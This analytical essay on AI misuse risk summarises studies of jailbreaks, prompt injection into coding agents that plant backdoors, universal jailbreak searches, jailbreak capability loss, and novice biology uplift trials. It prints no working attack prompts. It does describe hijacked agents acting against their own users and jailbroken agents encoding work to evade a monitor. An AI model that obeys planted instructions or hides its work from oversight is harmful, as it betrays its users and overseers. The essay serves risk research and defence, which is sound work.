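Some attacks fit more than one category. In one type of scenario from Gray Swan's competition, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but an attacker has planted instructions in the project to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished program. The agent has permission to edit the code and acts against its own user, so this is misdirection. But the attacker also benefits from the agent's programming skill, as in a jailbreak.

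How much the skill matters depends on the order. If the planted text tells the agent to delete a folder, a mediocre agent does as much damage as an excellent one. A backdoor that experienced reviewers will overlook takes more skill, and an open-ended order to find and copy whatever is most valuable leaves still more to the agent's judgement. Let a be the most damage that the agent's permissions allow and b the damage it is able to do with unlimited permissions. Then

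V = min(a, b)

Suppose an agent's permissions allow up to 10 units of damage (a), and the damage it is able to do (b) rises from 2 to 6 to 20 as models improve. Damage per successful attack then rises from 2 to 6 to 10, and only wider permissions can raise it further. Even a weak agent can delete a folder, so for that action permissions set the damage from the start.

The competition offers some evidence that stronger models aren't necessarily better at hiding the harmful actions attackers get them to take. Among attacks that got a Claude 4.5 model to take the harmful action, the share that also met the test's standards for hiding it fell as capability rose, from 41.9% for Haiku to 37.1% for Sonnet and 23.7% for Opus. Other companies' models showed no consistent pattern. Greater ability doesn't always help the attacker, at least when the model hasn't fully adopted the attacker's aim.

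An attack that fails to misdirect a model can still disrupt the owner's work, which may be all the attacker wants. In the *INFUSE* tests, hidden instructions took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but they cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 75.0% to 52.6%.

### What a fixed-skill attacker gains

A fixed-skill attacker who can make models fail does more damage over time only if other people entrust more to those models. The same trick may work for years. Attacks using rings of stones still beat a May 2024 version of the Go program KataGo that had been trained specifically against them. But owners can limit their losses without fixing the underlying weakness, either by relying on the model less or by having a person check its decisions.

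An attacker who uses misdirection gains from every permission that people give their agents and from every new agent that reads the planted text. Someone who could never invent such an attack might still copy one. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that worked, with minor changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that beat the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, also succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An agent's owner can reduce the damage by withdrawing permissions, though this makes the agent less useful.

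People harmed through a jailbreak have no such control. A fraud victim never chose to rely on the model or gave it access to anything, so only the developer's safeguards, the attacker's own shortcomings or defences against the crime itself can limit the harm. If the attacker can still get past the next model's safeguards, they gain its greater ability without needing more skill at jailbreaking and without anyone else trusting the model with more.

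## Whether the same attacker can still break into stronger models

The forecast mentioned earlier, that fixed-skill attackers may become ineffective, comes from an experiment without human attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) In each pair, one model tried to talk the other into answering harmful requests, using four published methods that imitate human attackers. The researchers first modified the attacking models so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. The 29 targets ranged from small open-weight models to leading commercial models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3.

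The attackers that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, broke into more targets. For most targets, success followed an S-shaped curve. Attackers well ahead of the target usually got through, success fell steeply once the target pulled ahead, and attackers far behind rarely succeeded. The median line across targets is

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

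where the gap is the logit of the attacker's test score minus the logit of the target's. The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. On this scale a rise from 95% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 54%, which makes sense because the first removes four-fifths of the remaining errors.

For their forecast, Panfilov and colleagues assume a human attacker who would score 0.898. Against a target that scores 0.85, the gap is 0.44, the right-hand side is −0.03, and the attacker succeeds with about 49% of requests. Against a target that scores 0.95, the gap is −0.77, the right-hand side is −2.12, and the success rate drops to about 11%. Under the growth condition given earlier, expected damage stays the same only if damage per success is about 4.6 times as high for the second model as for the first. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

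| Target's score | Predicted success | Growth in damage per success needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 49.3% | – |
| 0.898 (equal to the attacker) | 31.2% | 1.6-fold |
| 0.95 | 10.7% | 4.6-fold |
| 0.975 | 3.3% | 15-fold |
| 0.99 | 0.69% | 72-fold |

Near the top of the scale, halving a model's error rate cuts the attacker's chance of success to a little under a third of what it was. If this trend holds for human attackers, expected damage can keep growing only if the damage per success more than triples with each halving.

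### Weak points in the forecast

This pattern may not hold for people. The strongest attacking model scored about 0.62, so a human at 0.898 lies far outside the range of the data. A score on an academic test is also a poor measure of cunning. The attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social science than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues think this may reflect psychological insight, which a person can have without much scientific knowledge. People also reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, whereas the automated attackers started afresh each time.

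In the study, an attack succeeds if at least one of up to 25 tries works using the best of the four methods, so the 11% success rate depends on how many tries the attacker makes. If every try had the same independent chance of working, ten times as many tries would raise the rate to about 69%. The real increase would be smaller, because a request that fails 25 times is probably one the model consistently refuses.

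The test also has a ceiling. If 3% of its questions had faulty answer keys, no model could reliably score above 0.97, and the formula would never predict a success rate below about 5%, however capable models became.

The most informative exceptions are four early Llama models from Meta, which resisted attacks far better than their scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line. Three belonged to the Llama 2 family, which sometimes refused harmless requests too, and the fourth, Llama 3 8B, seems to have been trained on examples of attacks. Later Llama releases followed the usual trend again. Safety training can evidently make a model much more resistant than the trend predicts, but a developer's later models can lose that advantage.

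The same doubt applies to the other 25 targets. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, and developers rarely publish how much they spend on that training. The curve may therefore partly reflect safety training rather than capability.

### How long human experts take

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs people to attack models, often in partnership with the companies that make them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so none of those models was capable enough to keep skilled attackers out.

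In one comparison, AISI timed how long its experts took to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They broke into the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar jailbreak, though a novice could also use one that an expert had shared.

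These experts weren't fixed-skill attackers. Davies, who leads the team, says the attackers develop more sophisticated systems each time defenders make progress. Someone with only the skills the experts had in the first test would presumably have needed more than seven hours for the second. However, two systems are too few to show a trend. Davies also reports that among recent models from different companies, some take about 30 minutes to break into and others about five hours, so part of the 40-fold difference could come from AISI's choice of systems.

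The time needed to break into a model depends even more on the kind of harm. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. For those other requests, the model was no harder for an expert to break into than the easy system in the first comparison. Some protection has since spread to hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

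A 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak can reduce an attacker's chance of success by much less than 40-fold. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of trying, and takes on average 10 minutes with the old model and seven hours with the new one. If the attacker gives up after an hour, the chance of success falls from nearly 100% to 13%, and damage per success has to grow 7.5-fold to keep expected damage level. If the attacker keeps going for ten hours, the chance falls only to 76%, and damage per success has to grow by about a third. Real searches won't be this regular, but the example shows how much the chance of success depends on patience, which Amodei thinks many violent people lack.

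Ordinary participants in a contest did worse than AISI's experts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models in a public competition in November 2026. About 2.8% of the messages got a model to break its safeguards. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each.

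Some of the others may have sent only a few messages before losing interest. Still, the results suggest that "fixed skill" covers very different attackers, from the majority who never succeeded to a minority who succeeded repeatedly. A single success in the contest is also much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

### The same attacks on successive models

A fairer test of the access premise keeps the attack the same while the model changes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues came close to this in *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). They tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques, plus 500 expert-guided combinations, on four leading models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

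FAR.AI, which ran the tests, also estimated what an attacker with its tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. For the two models that withstood the attacks, the table uses the lower bound from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
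|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise raised the share of combinations that worked from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the experts found nothing on the other two models, and their gains were mostly in areas where random search had already succeeded. So with the right software, an attacker who knows very little can find the weak spots of a weakly defended model.

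Newer versions weren't always harder to break. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A model with a zero in the table may still be breakable, because the team deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026, because of a jailbreak that gave help with hacking. Access returned on 1 July, after a fix.

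In another set of automated attacks, the success rate fell and then rose across three successive Claude models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested each model with the same 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judging models agreed. Attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% on the newest, Claude Fable 5.1, even though it resisted hidden instructions better on Anthropic's benchmark.

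Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the attacker wasn't quite constant. The change of attacker could explain some of the increase, though probably not all of it. With one kind of attack, success on requests that endanger children fell by almost half from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker alone wouldn't cause. Franco considers the direction of the overall change defensible but not its exact size.

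Fable 5 also did better partly because it gave no answer to 44% of the attempts. Among answered attempts, attacks that kept searching for a way through succeeded at similar rates on the three models: 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%, from oldest to newest. Attacks that made a single persuasive request succeeded 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the time.

An attacker who knows only a few old tricks would do much worse, and can now rarely break into Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Franco tried well-known fixed disguises about 47,000 times on each model, and they worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Timm and colleagues used a computer to recombine tricks, many of them also public, and these still worked on two other companies' models.

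### Capability or spending on safeguards

If capability itself makes models harder to break, the attacker's chance of success falls automatically as models improve, which is what the bounded-loss argument requires. If models are harder to break because developers spend money on safeguards, the chance falls only where developers choose to spend, and only for as long as they do.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of size and safety training by testing models of many sizes with and without that training. Most of their tests used classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam and not spam, because it is easy to tell whether an attack on a classifier has worked. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. In judging film reviews, an attack that nearly always fooled the smallest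 model fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. But in detecting spam, one model was fooled less often than another more than 50 times its size.

Training on examples of attacks reduced attack success much more reliably. On several tasks, it cut the success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models still needed this training, but they needed fewer examples to reach the same level of resistance. They also coped better when the attack changed slightly, although a bigger change defeated models of every size.

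Howe and colleagues also compared how attack and defence scale. At every model size they studied, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computing power. The gap narrowed as models grew, so defence might eventually have the advantage, but their largest models were tiny by today's standards. A fixed attacker is in a worse position than this result suggests, because its computing power doesn't increase. Suppose the computing power needed for an attack grows with the square root of the amount the defender uses. A defender who uses four times as much then only doubles what the attacker needs, but a fixed attacker still falls behind.

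Smaller studies also find that a model's size alone is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computing power an attack takes, finds that the benefit of a larger model depends on the type of attack. Among the seven models in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger ones tended to resist better, but the trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62% of the time on Mistral 7B and 18% on Llama 3.1 8B, a model of nearly the same size. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt cut success from 50% to 10% on Mistral and from 45% to 5% on Llama, without making either model more capable. The safety reminder results come from only 20 attacks and an imperfect automatic judge.

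For recent models attacked by humans, AISI found that scores on a hard science test explain only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which quantifies the weak correlation that Davies reported. Panfilov and colleagues found that test scores explain most of it (R² = 0.83, without the four early Llama models). The two results may be compatible, because the targets of Panfilov and colleagues ranged from very weak to very strong, while the models in the competition behind AISI's figure were probably closer together in ability. Capability may well improve resistance across a wide range of models, but differences in safeguards seem to matter much more among the models that an attacker would actually choose between. AISI also warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if the weaker model that monitors it doesn't keep up.

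The clearest evidence comes from cases where resistance changes but capability hardly does. Davies's team needed 30 times as long to break a model for biological requests as to break the same model for other requests, a difference that general capability can't explain. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar case. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received an early variant of OpenAI's flagship model with its outside filters switched off, and the model rarely refused on one test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that test. Both variants shared the same underlying model, so greater capability didn't cause the refusals. However, the test used no jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how hard the updated model would be to break.

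The argument for bounded losses still partly holds, because developers have put the most effort into safeguards against biological misuse, where a single success could do the most damage. If they keep doing so, the chance of success will fall fastest where the damage per success is highest. But Gray Swan's November tests found that a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of getting past the biological weapons safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 6.2% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For fraud, harassment and other harms that get less attention, an attacker may have much the same access as before, or better. In Franco's tests of Fable 5.1, requests involving criminal and economic harm succeeded 13.5% of the time, the highest rate of any category.

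### When the attacker can choose the model

The comparison so far has been between an old model and its replacement. But an attacker refused by one model can try others, so the damage they can expect to cause depends on whichever model gives them the best combination of chance of success and damage per success.

Suppose that a success on the model scoring 0.85 does 1 unit of damage, and a success on the one scoring 0.95 does 3. With the success rates from the forecast, expected damage per attempt is 0.49 on the old model and 0.32 on the new one. Expected damage therefore falls by a third if the new model replaces the old. If the old model stays available, as an open-weight model would, the attacker can keep using it and expected damage stays at 0.49. If a rival company then releases a model on which the attacker succeeds 40% of the time and each success does 2.5 units of damage, expected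 damage rises to 1.0, even though the best-defended model has become much harder to break.

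## How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards may not get its full ability. Many jailbreaks bury the request in a long story or write it in code, and the model can lose track of the question while working through this. It may then comply fully but give a wrong answer. If this loss of ability grew as models improved, it could offset some of the ability that attackers would otherwise gain.

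### Measuring the loss

Testing whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work is difficult and dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal performance that is lost when someone uses it through a jailbreak:

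tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answers, so refusals don't affect it. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right, but only 60% of those it answers under a jailbreak. The tax is the 20-point drop divided by the original 80, or 25%, so the model keeps a share r = 0.75 of its ability.

The team tried eight kinds of attack on three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some attacks barely reduced a model's accuracy, while others cut its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. In one failure, the model showed detailed working for a word problem about smugglers' pay but got the pay rises wrong and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

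An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. Some attacks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time but lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

Retraining the model until it stopped refusing was one of the attacks that reduced its ability least, so r can be close to 1 for open-weight models. The result also shows that the refusal training hadn't destroyed the underlying ability.

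### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that, for most attacks, the jailbreak tax (the loss of ability caused by a jailbreak) was about as high for the largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, as for the versions with 8 and 70 billion. In May 2025 Anthropic counted such losses in favour of its safeguards, noting that "even successful jailbreaks can substantially degrade model capabilities".

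A year later, a team at the same company found that this protection was disappearing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers, and 19 encoded the request in some way. The team worded each question ten ways and counted the best result, since a real attacker would also look for the wording that worked best.

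The table shows accuracy averaged over the five tests. The last column is the average of the five separate losses, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from the other two columns. With "maximum thinking", the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Jailbroken accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
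| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The attacker benefits in two ways, because the stronger model is more accurate to begin with and loses a smaller share of that accuracy when jailbroken. From the top row to the bottom, normal accuracy rises by a factor of 1.37. The share that survives a jailbreak rises from 0.67 to 0.92, also a factor of about 1.37. Jailbroken accuracy therefore rises by a factor of 1.87.

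Even this may understate the change, because guessing alone scores 25% on the graduate-level science test, which has four options per question. Jailbreaks cut Haiku 4.5's lead over guessing from 39.6 percentage points to 14.1, a loss of 64%. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the lead fell from 67.4 points to 62.3, a loss of 8%.

A jailbroken model usually did about as well as an ordinary model one or two steps below it, so the jailbreak tax can also be seen as a delay. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests.

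Much of the improvement comes from better decoding of the disguised request. On the graduate-level questions, success at decoding a question correlated strongly with answering it correctly (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Attacks that relied on role play or misleading instructions barely reduced the performance of any model more capable than Haiku.

This may explain why the two studies disagree about stronger models. In the attacks that reduced ability most in Nikolić and colleagues' tests, a second language model rewrote the prompt. It was instructed not to change the question, but if it garbled part of it anyway, the target model could not recover the lost information, however capable it was. A code, by contrast, preserves the whole question for any model that can read it. Neither team tested this explanation.

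For the growth of damage, the disagreement matters less than it might seem, since only a tax that rises with capability would slow it.

### Where the loss remains large

The share of accuracy lost to jailbreaking did rise in one of the tests by Zhu and colleagues, which asked about planning DNA-cloning experiments. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's normal accuracy from 75.8% to 97.0%, but raised its jailbroken accuracy only about half as many points, from 62.7% to 73.2%. The share lost therefore grew from 17% to 25%.

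Jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the graduate-level science test and by 12.0% on a biology test that relies mainly on recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak competes with reasoning about the question, and that small errors then build up over several steps. They treat the pattern as suggestive because they used only five tests, which also differ in other ways. In mathematics, however, Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks didn't consistently reduce accuracy more on harder problems.

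If errors build up, agents should lose more ability than chatbots, because their tasks take many steps. A preliminary experiment suggests that they do. Zhu's team applied nine jailbreaks to a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse, and had it use tools to do open-ended biology research. Its average score fell by 40% from a normal 58.6%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak. The same model lost 8% to 15% on the question sets.

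Some of these jailbreaks required the agent to encode its work to hide it from a monitor, which it did only part of the time. Hiding all of it might reduce the agent's ability further, though a better-designed attack might preserve more. The experiment covered only one model, so it can't show whether stronger agents lose a larger share of their ability than weaker ones.

The main results also cover only Claude models, though Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for others. The team tested harmless questions and assumed that jailbreaks would degrade answers about weapons by the same amount. Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current filters, so the average loss includes many attacks that would be useless to an attacker.

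The attacks that can still get past the filters matter more. Some codes that often passed reduced the model's ability by about a third. The strongest known attack lowered the most capable model's accuracy on these questions by only about 2%. A fixed-skill attacker limited to a clumsier method gets less from the model, but a developer can't assume that every attacker is limited in this way. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on this loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe. Clymer and colleagues' assumption that a jailbroken model keeps all its ability is nearly right for the best attacks on question answering.

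### Harmful output from 23 models

Accuracy on harmless questions is an indirect measure. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined harmful material itself, collecting more than 80,000 examples from 23 models. The examples covered 15 categories, including fraud, hate speech and weapons. The models wrote this material while doing ordinary-looking jobs the researchers gave them, not in response to disguised harmful requests.

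The team gave each model two scores. The harmfulness score combined an automatic rating of the model's text with the share of comparisons in which another AI model judged that text more harmful than a competing model's. The diversity score measured how varied the text was. The team then compared both scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

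More capable models produced more varied harmful material (r = 0.55, p = 0.018). The correlation between capability and harmfulness was weaker (r = 0.35, p = 0.149), and one at least that strong would appear about 15% of the time if the two were unrelated. These p-values fit a sample of about 18 models, so the comparison probably left out some of the 23.

Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that "both harmfulness and diversity grow with model capability". Their statistics support this for diversity but show only a possible trend for harmfulness, which is the more relevant measure here because it is closer to damage per success. A model that can produce more kinds of harmful material may be useful to more attackers without making any one success more damaging.

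The team also compared five sizes of one model, Qwen 3.5, so differences between companies don't affect this comparison. The two largest versions use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

| Qwen 3.5 version, by parameters | Harmfulness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 9 billion | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 27 billion | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 35 billion (3 billion in use) | 0.61 | 0.50 |
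| 122 billion (10 billion in use) | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The three larger versions scored well above the two smaller ones, but harmfulness didn't rise steadily with size. The 4-billion-parameter version scored higher than the 9-billion one, and the 27-billion version scored highest. Ma and colleagues suggest that harmfulness depends more on the number of parameters in use at a time than on the total. The 35-billion version doesn't fit this explanation well, since it uses fewer parameters at a time than the smallest version and still scored 0.61.

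These scores reflect how harmful a text looks to an automatic judge, which may rate instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work. Some categories also require little skill. A weak model can probably write abuse as vicious as a strong model's, so including hate speech in the average may hide a clearer trend in fraud or malicious software.

### Reasoning models: the chance of success and the harm in the answer

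Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, separate two effects that this might have on misuse. Reasoning gives a model more opportunities to notice that a request is harmful, which lowers the chance that a jailbreak succeeds. It also tends to make answers more detailed, which makes each success more harmful. In their formula, the harm in an answer is

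H = Σ f(topic) × h(topic)

where f is how dangerous a topic is, h is how much detail the answer gives about it, and the sum runs over all the topics in the answer. They derive the lower chance of success from their assumptions about how reasoning works. They simply assume the increase in detail, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

In the researchers' own experiment, volunteers compared harmful answers from reasoning models and ordinary ones. They judged the answer from OpenAI's o1 more harmful 1.73 times as often as the one from GPT-4o, with each draw counted as half for each model. For a pair of Qwen models, the ratio was only 1.06.

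Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, measured both effects on two pairs of open-weight models, each made up of a reasoning model and a similar model without the extra reasoning training. The last column gives each model's skill at manipulating a simulated victim in phishing conversations, where an attacker tries to trick someone into giving up information or running malicious software.

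| Model | Jailbreak success | Manipulation skill (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.6% | 2.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73.9% | 2.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.1% | 1.61 |
| R1-70B (reasoning) | 74.6% | 1.96 |

In both pairs, jailbreaks worked less often on the reasoning model, but that model was better at manipulation. To exclude differences in refusal rates, the team also compared each pair's answers to questions both models had answered harmfully. Automatic scorers generally rated the reasoning models' answers as more helpful to the wrongdoer, though such scorers may favour long, well-organised answers whether or not they are right.

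Under the growth condition given earlier, a success on DeepSeek-R1 would have to do 14% more damage than one on DeepSeek-V3 for expected damage to stay level. R1's manipulation score is 33% higher than V3's. Nobody knows how a point on that scale relates to the money victims lose, and a higher score helps only an attacker who can put the model to use. Still, a modest gain in quality could outweigh the lower success rate.

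Success rates based only on final answers may also be too low for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues found that on four tests, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contained harmful material more often than its final answers did. Sometimes the model worked out useful help in its reasoning, then flagged the problem and refused, so an attacker who could read the reasoning would still get the help.

Reasoning does not always make a model refuse more often. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports a test of three sizes of Qwen3 on 2,000 harmful requests, with the model's reasoning switched on and off. Switching it on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion version, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion version, and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion version. The larger versions gave harmful answers less often than the smaller ones without reasoning,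 but with it the largest gave them about as often as the smallest.

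## How much of a model's advice an unskilled person can use

A jailbroken model can keep nearly all its ability and still be little use to someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, or can't follow the good ones. The best evidence on how much an unskilled person gets from a model comes from biology, where researchers have given beginners a task, let some consult AI models, and compared their results with those of beginners who had only the internet.

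### How an uplift trial works

Researchers call such an experiment an uplift trial. In the simplest version, everyone gets the same task, time and equipment, and researchers randomly choose who may use the models. With enough participants, the two groups should start out about equally skilled, so if the group with models does better, the models are probably the reason. If 20% of the group with models succeed and 10% of the other group do, the uplift is twofold. The comparison group can still search the web, read textbooks and watch videos, so the trial measures what the models add beyond the help anyone can already get, which is the same idea as marginal damage.

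One weakness is that participants know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. People who expect a model to help may work differently from people who know they don't have one.

A single trial also shows only how much one generation of models helps. To find out whether the help grows, researchers would have to repeat the trial with similar people and newer models. One large laboratory trial in 2025 cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of the companies whose models the trial tested released new ones before its eight weeks of laboratory work ended.

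### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology on eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, using models on alternate tasks. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each, with or without models. Participants with model access could use several leading models from mid-2025, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

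After statistical adjustment, novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and just over 17% with models, or about three and a half times as many. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. Multiplying the accuracy itself by 4.16 would give about 21%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1, which would mean no effect.

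In one study, novices using models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, the novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts using the internet and 5.1% for novices using the internet.

Even so, the models often did better without the novices. The table compares scores with and without novices on four tests. The scores for models alone come from the best model, except on the human pathogen test, where the score is an average.

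| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Novices' score as a share of the models' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 51% |
| LAB-Bench (biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% | 70% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% | 132% |

The last column is a rough measure of u, the share of a model's ability that the user can use. On the molecular biology test, the novices would have nearly doubled their score by handing in the best model's answers unchanged, so their own skill, or the way they used the models, limited their score.

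Participants struggled partly because they had difficulty knowing when to trust the models. About 83% of those with models tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to think when models gave different answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A person who doesn't know the subject may reject correct answers when checking them. The novices were also overconfident. When they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

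The models gave no advantage on one long virology task. Participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and suspect that participants therefore didn't need the models' help to find it.

An ordinary attacker might get less from the same models, because some of these participants, though new to biology, had experience testing language models and writing prompts. Safeguards don't seem to have held participants back much, since about 90% of those with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. But that figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, and some of the tests were general science exams with little for a model to refuse.

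### Novices in a laboratory

Making something by hand takes more than correct advice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Its main evidence on laboratory work is the trial whose cost METR reported. The research organisation Active Site ran that trial between June and August 2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and their only training was in safety, plus four hours of general lessons on using language models. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet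 alone. Because the models ran without their usual safety filters, the trial largely assumed that novices could get help from them and measured how useful that help was.

Four participants with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without models (6.6%). Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that few participants succeeded because success required completing all three tasks, so one or two lucky people could change the result.

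Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of participants would succeed with models and 18.8% without. A panel of forecasters and subject experts expected 27% and 12%. The true rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

The researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because this range includes 1, the result is compatible with no uplift, or even with a lower chance of success. It also makes a large uplift from those models unlikely. They estimated an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit.

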